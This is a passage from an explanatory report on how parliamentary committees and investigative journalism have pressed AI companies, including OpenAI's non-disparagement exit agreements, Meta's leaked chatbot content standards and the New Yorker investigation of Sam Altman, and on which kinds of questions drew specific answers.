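The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the findings. The companies had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they used different thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The committee therefore proposed a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release.

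### What compulsion changed

The threat of a subpoena got three companies to appear before lawmakers in New York, which no reporter at a product event could have done. It is harder to show that the threat improved their answers. Meta came without one, and its answer on risk had no more substance than the others'. In London, all four companies attended by invitation, and some gave more specific answers than they had in New York.

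Other differences between the two sessions may explain more than the oath does. A question about binding rules is easier to answer than one about the probability of an AI catastrophe, because a company can decide its position in a meeting but nobody knows the probability. The Commons committee had also sent its questions beforehand, and the companies had just seen which answers were poorly received in New York.

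The oath seems to have done little to make the answers more substantive, because it carries no penalty for vagueness. It may even have discouraged estimates. Amodei and Huang had both given figures when they were not under oath, but none of the four sworn representatives gave one. But the representatives may have lacked the authority to speak as freely as a chief executive. An oath is more useful for questions about past events, where a witness's answers can be checked against records. The question about the dismissed researchers was of that kind, but OpenAI had sent someone who did not know the answer.

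Asking several companies the same question helped more. Larter's remark about standards might have passed for an answer at a Google event, but it was much easier to recognise as a deflection beside Booth-Smith's plain statement that rules should be mandatory. The questioning in New York also produced a public record of questions and answers, so critics can judge those answers more confidently than Altman's replies at DevDay.

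Lawmakers can also ask for documents, which may settle more questions than testimony. The Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how fast the company was developing AI. Anthropic declined on 4 December, repeating McCandlish's argument that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said Anthropic could show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason for declining applies to a confidential copy only if the company expects the committee to leak it.

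## What press scrutiny has changed at AI companies

Reporters can publish a document they have been given and ask the company to explain it, but they can't put a chief executive under oath or order a company to hand over documents. Reporters who published documents this way got OpenAI in May 2024 and Meta in August 2025 to change written rules within days. A much longer investigation of Altman in April 2026 produced no comparable change.

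### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and other former employees were also saying remarkably little. Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the company equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

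OpenAI did not respond before Vox published the article. Its answers then changed over the next five days.

| When | What OpenAI said | What it left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| After publication | It had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and would not do so if they refused to sign | Whether it had threatened to |
| When Piper asked if this was a change of policy | "This statement reflects reality" | Whether it was a change |
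| 18 May, Altman on X | The exit documents had contained such a provision, OpenAI had never used it, and he had not known about it | How the provision got there |
| 22 May, fuller statement | OpenAI would drop the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, unless the ban bound both sides | Whether it could still stop critics from selling their shares |

The reply about reality is a deflection, because Piper had asked whether the policy was new and the spokesperson answered only that the earlier statement was true. That statement may well have been true, since Vox reported no case in which OpenAI had cancelled anyone's equity after they refused to sign. But the threat of losing equity can keep people silent even if the company never carries it out.

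Altman's apology had more substance. He admitted that the provision existed, and he made a claim about his own knowledge that documents could call into question. Vox published such documents four days later, from hundreds of leaked pages:

- A letter told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed it.
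- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism.
- Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, on 10 April 2023. Those papers allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could take part in share sales.

A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clauses, because executives sign long legal documents their lawyers prepare. But it let Vox ask how the clauses got into the papers without his knowledge, which was a much harder question to answer. In another deflection, Kwon replied that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the papers he had signed.

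OpenAI is a private company, so employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. It had warned one former employee that it would shut him out of future sales unless he signed. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That is at best a partial reply, because the warning depended on whether he signed, not on where he worked.

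On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. The exception for agreements that bound both sides may explain why it didn't release them all.

OpenAI might have changed the terms eventually without the Vox article. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But that same spring, when a departing employee wanted another week, a company representative still told them to sign within seven days. OpenAI reversed the terms six days after the article came out, and much of the pressure came from its own employees, whose money the clause put at risk. Vox's sources described a firestorm among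 employees, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives had to answer questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May.

The change seems to have lasted, but the evidence is indirect. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how a new group of whistleblowers criticised OpenAI in public in early June 2024, including over the exit agreements. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to let them support part of Musk's case against the company, according to Fortune (2025), and one of them accused Altman of lying to staff about what he had known. Jacob Coxon, another former employee, testified in New York in October 2026. A copy of OpenAI's current exit agreement would be better evidence. The reversal covered only criticism, and employees who share confidential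 information can still lose their jobs, as the reported dismissals in autumn 2026 suggest.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta had started to change its chatbot rules before the public knew about them. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training the company's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Other passages let them produce false medical information or help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

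Reuters sent Meta questions in early August 2025 and published its report on 14 August. In between, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Meta may have had a stricter policy that the document misstated, but then several departments missed the mistake. Reuters quotes no explanation from Stone of how this happened.

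Some of Stone's other answers were unusually direct. He said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations, that it had enforced its rules inconsistently, and that it had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta had no comment on the passage about race. It also declined to provide the new version of the document, so outsiders knew roughly what Meta had deleted but not what it had written instead.

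The document seems to have had an effect that earlier reporting did not. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Meta had dismissed the newspaper's tests as contrived. It is harder for a company to dismiss a rule its own lawyers approved than a chatbot's bad reply, which it can call a rare malfunction. In Meta's defence, the document doesn't show how often chatbots gave the replies it permitted. It also set some limits on sexual descriptions of children under 13 and stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily the ones Meta preferred.

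Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report came out. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta and OpenAI also strengthened their checks on users' ages. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls.

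Meta was still tightening its rules five months after the report, but the suspension was meant to be temporary and did not cover Meta's main assistant. Researchers can test whether a chatbot flirts with an account registered to a 14-year-old, but they can't check whether Meta has kept the deleted passages out of its standards unless Meta publishes the document or somebody leaks it again.

### The investigation of Altman

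*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an investigation in The New Yorker, drew on far more material, including about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for OpenAI's board in 2023. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of what he called a consistent pattern in Altman's behaviour, and the first item is "Lying". Farrow wrote on X that he had worked on the story for a year and a half and that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people. Altman gave them more than a dozen interviews.

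Two of the most checkable allegations concern a safety review and a promise of computing capacity. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's account that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a board member, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing capacity to the team that Sutskever and Leike led, but that four employees put the real share at 1 to 2 percent.

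Much of the rest depends on people's memories of private conversations, and Altman often said he did not remember what they described. Someone with knowledge of one conversation said that after his dismissal, Altman told Mira Murati his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman did not recall this. People on a call with the board said that when directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean that he would keep lying. Altman did not recall saying it, but thought he might have meant that he tried to be a unifying force.

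Under the clarity taxonomy, these are claims of ignorance. They may be honest, since few people remember the exact words of a stressful call more than two years later. But nobody can disprove them without a recording, so readers have to decide whom to believe. Some of the witnesses also compete with Altman, since Murati, Sutskever and Dario Amodei (whose private notes contain similar criticisms) all run rival AI companies.

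Altman replied in a blog post on 10 April, hours after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house. He called the article "incendiary", described himself as conflict-averse and "a flawed person", and said he regretted how he had handled the dispute with his old board. He doesn't mention the safety panel or the missing approvals in the long extracts in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

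It is hard to name a rule that OpenAI changed because of the article, and Altman kept his job. Three of the directors who moved to fire him in 2023 lost their seats after he fought back. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI chose Bret Taylor, now its chairman, after close conversations with Altman. Taylor told a court in May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*.

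Officials did begin asking questions that month, but mainly because of other reporting. On 16 April The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold, to about $35 billion. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The footnotes to the request cite the Journal and Reuters, not The New Yorker. The Journal also linked the request to this reporting in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

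Ten Republican-led states then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care. The West Virginia Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, gives protecting public employees' pension funds as one reason. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* says the states want OpenAI to publicly disclose conflicts of interest and executives' transactions. The listing has been postponed, so investors can't yet see whether OpenAI will disclose them.

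The difference probably depends more on what readers could do about the reporting than on its quality. OpenAI could delete a clause, and Meta could delete a paragraph. Securities regulators have powers over undisclosed conflicts of interest. Only OpenAI's board has the job of deciding whether its chief executive is honest enough, and it supports him. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) ends on the similar question of whether any of the legal issues could stop OpenAI or change its course.

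Press reports can also have slower effects that are hard to trace. Campaigners and lawmakers can reuse a well-documented article for years. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about what they called a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's conduct (The Verge, 2024). Two nonprofits drew on media coverage, legal documents and insiders' accounts to compile *The OpenAI Files* (Nolan, 2025).

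### Evidence from other industries

A few AI cases can't show how much journalism restrains companies in general, because people remember the articles that worked. Research on other industries provides better evidence. A 2022 study by the accounting researchers Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter looked at how violations at listed American companies' facilities changed after a nearby local newspaper closed, and compared them with violations at facilities elsewhere.

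Researchers call this design difference-in-differences. Suppose penalties rose by 20 percent in places that lost a newspaper and by 5 percent in similar places that kept theirs. A 5 percent rise would probably have happened anyway, so researchers attribute the remaining 15 points to the closure. In the real data, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, which suggests that offences increased more in severity than in number.

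Newspapers often close because the local economy is failing, and struggling companies may also cut corners. The researchers tested for this and concluded that economic conditions did not explain the result. However, they could count only violations that regulators caught, so if newspapers help regulators find offences, the true increase was larger than the recorded one.

The finding applies only loosely to AI companies. Local newspapers cover factories that must obey detailed rules on pollution and workplace safety, and an inspector can fine a factory when a reporter finds a breach. AI developers are subject to few such rules. National newspapers also cover them heavily, so they are unlikely ever to escape press scrutiny entirely.

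An older study, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, fits the Vox case more closely. It examined how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases, the media 13 percent and the SEC only 7 percent. Employees know what is happening and reporters can publish it, so a contract that stops employees from talking makes both less able to expose wrongdoing.

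### Access, ownership and licensing

Companies decide which reporters meet their leaders. In August 2025, a week after a troubled launch of its GPT-5 models, OpenAI invited ten reporters to dinner in San Francisco with Altman, Lightcap and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* says that companies normally let reporters dine with a chief executive only off the record, if at all. This one was on the record until dessert, and the executives answered nearly every question.

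At the dinner, Altman frankly admitted, "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout." He meant that OpenAI had cut off older models without warning, although some users were deeply attached to them. He also said that revenue from developers had roughly doubled in 48 hours, a claim that could be checked against the company's accounts. He was vaguer on the question closest to safety, calling the share of users with intense attachments to a model "very small" but, as Platformer quotes him, giving no number. With hundreds of millions of users, a tenth of one percent would be hundreds of thousands of people.

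OpenAI had chosen the guests and the timing, and Platformer wrote that the company was "clearly doing damage control". The restaurant was so loud that the writer, Casey Newton, had to rely partly on handwritten notes, which makes it harder to check an answer against the exact question. Still, unlike a blog post, the event let ten reporters hear and challenge the same reply.

Interviewers may leave safety aside because they cover other subjects, not only because they are friendly. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has interviewed Altman several times. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says openly that he kept to his usual interests, in this case Altman's background and OpenAI's business. He published the full transcript, and interviewed Altman again seven months later for Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. These are reasonable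 interviews for his readers. But a chief executive who can give plenty of business interviews has less need to speak to someone like Chris Anderson, who asked at TED how many people had left the safety team.

A company can also own the programme that interviews its leaders. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it was buying TBPN, a daily technology talk show, and promised that the hosts would keep control of their editorial decisions. Viewers can partly test that promise by comparing how the show and its competitors cover bad news about OpenAI, but they can't see which questions the hosts decide not to ask when OpenAI's leaders are guests. Leaders can also do without interviewers by publishing long essays, as Zuckerberg and Amodei did.

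Licensing deals create a less direct conflict of interest. AI companies pay publishers to use their articles, and the publishers of all three investigations made such deals with the companies they covered. Vox Media, which owned Vox, announced one with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after the second article on the exit agreements. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, signed one with OpenAI that August. Reuters began licensing its news to Meta in October 2024, ten months before it published the chatbot rules.

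The deals evidently did not stop these investigations, but readers cannot know whether editors dropped other articles because of a deal. Publishers can also have a motive to cover an AI company harshly. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI over the use of its articles since 2023, so its readers have as much reason to want a disclosure as readers of a paper with a deal. Newton discloses his partner's job at Anthropic whenever he writes about AI, so readers can decide for themselves how much to allow for it.

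### The companies' complaints

Altman's main complaint about The New Yorker's article was about his safety. He wrote that someone had warned him it came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed this aside, but after the attack he thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

Altman's warning about the article's tone deserves to be taken seriously, since his family was asleep in the house when it was attacked. But TheWrap reports no evidence that the attacker had read the article, and the warning does not show that any of the article's claims are wrong. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Newton wrote that "the public's disdain for AI was not invented by journalists" and objected that AI executives had themselves spent a decade describing the technology in existential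 terms.

Complaints about accuracy deserve more weight, because readers can check them. The Associated Press had to correct its story about DevDay within hours. Companies can also fairly object when an article relies on anonymous sources or rivals, as parts of The New Yorker's article did. They can object, too, when a headline presents what a rule allows a chatbot to do as what the chatbot usually does. Reuters avoided that mistake by describing what Meta's standards permitted. Vox added OpenAI's statements to its first article as they arrived. Its second article called the company's new commitments "a huge step forward" and listed what was still missing.

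Another common complaint is that reporters allow too little time for a reply. That was a real risk for OpenAI in May 2024, when its first statement arrived after publication. But the company then had five days, during which it received several more questions, and it still did not explain how the clauses got into papers that Altman had signed. Meta had up to two weeks and deleted the worst passages in that time.

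### Questions that have drawn specific answers

Reporters were most effective with OpenAI and Meta when they asked about a specific passage in a document. A company can answer a general question like "Does Meta protect children?" with an assurance. But if reporters ask why a written rule allows something, the company has to defend the rule, disown it, as both OpenAI and Meta did, or say that the document is fake.

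Asking for the document can work even better, as Toner found when she requested the safety approvals. The audience also learns something definite if the company refuses. Meta openly declined to publish its revised standards, so nobody can accuse it of pretending to have published them.

The order of questions can matter too. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees interviewed people who were either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to ask about the facts before revealing their evidence judged 85 percent of the suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for those without the training. Guilty suspects who didn't know what evidence the interviewer had were more likely to contradict it. Vox's reporting followed a similar order, though perhaps by accident. Altman had already said he knew nothing of the clause when the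 papers with his signature came out.

Unlike an interviewer questioning a suspect in a staged theft, a reporter has a duty to show a company the evidence before publishing. The reporter can still ask the chief executive an open question first, then send the document and ask again. An executive who forgot something can then correct the first answer.

Several of the weaker answers followed questions with two parts. Vox asked "whether and how" the clauses got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon answered neither part. Vox might have learned more by asking, "Did Mr Altman read this page before he signed it?" The same applies to the question about share sales, which covered past use and future plans. "Will OpenAI let former employees sell their shares if they refuse to sign?" can be answered yes or no.

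When a reply is vague, asking a narrower question on the same subject tends to work better than changing the subject. At TED, Altman hinted at something about a competitor, then openly refused to answer when Anderson followed up. Piper asked OpenAI whether its statement was a change of policy and printed the four-word reply in full, so readers could see that it did not answer the question. Altman acknowledged the provision the next day.
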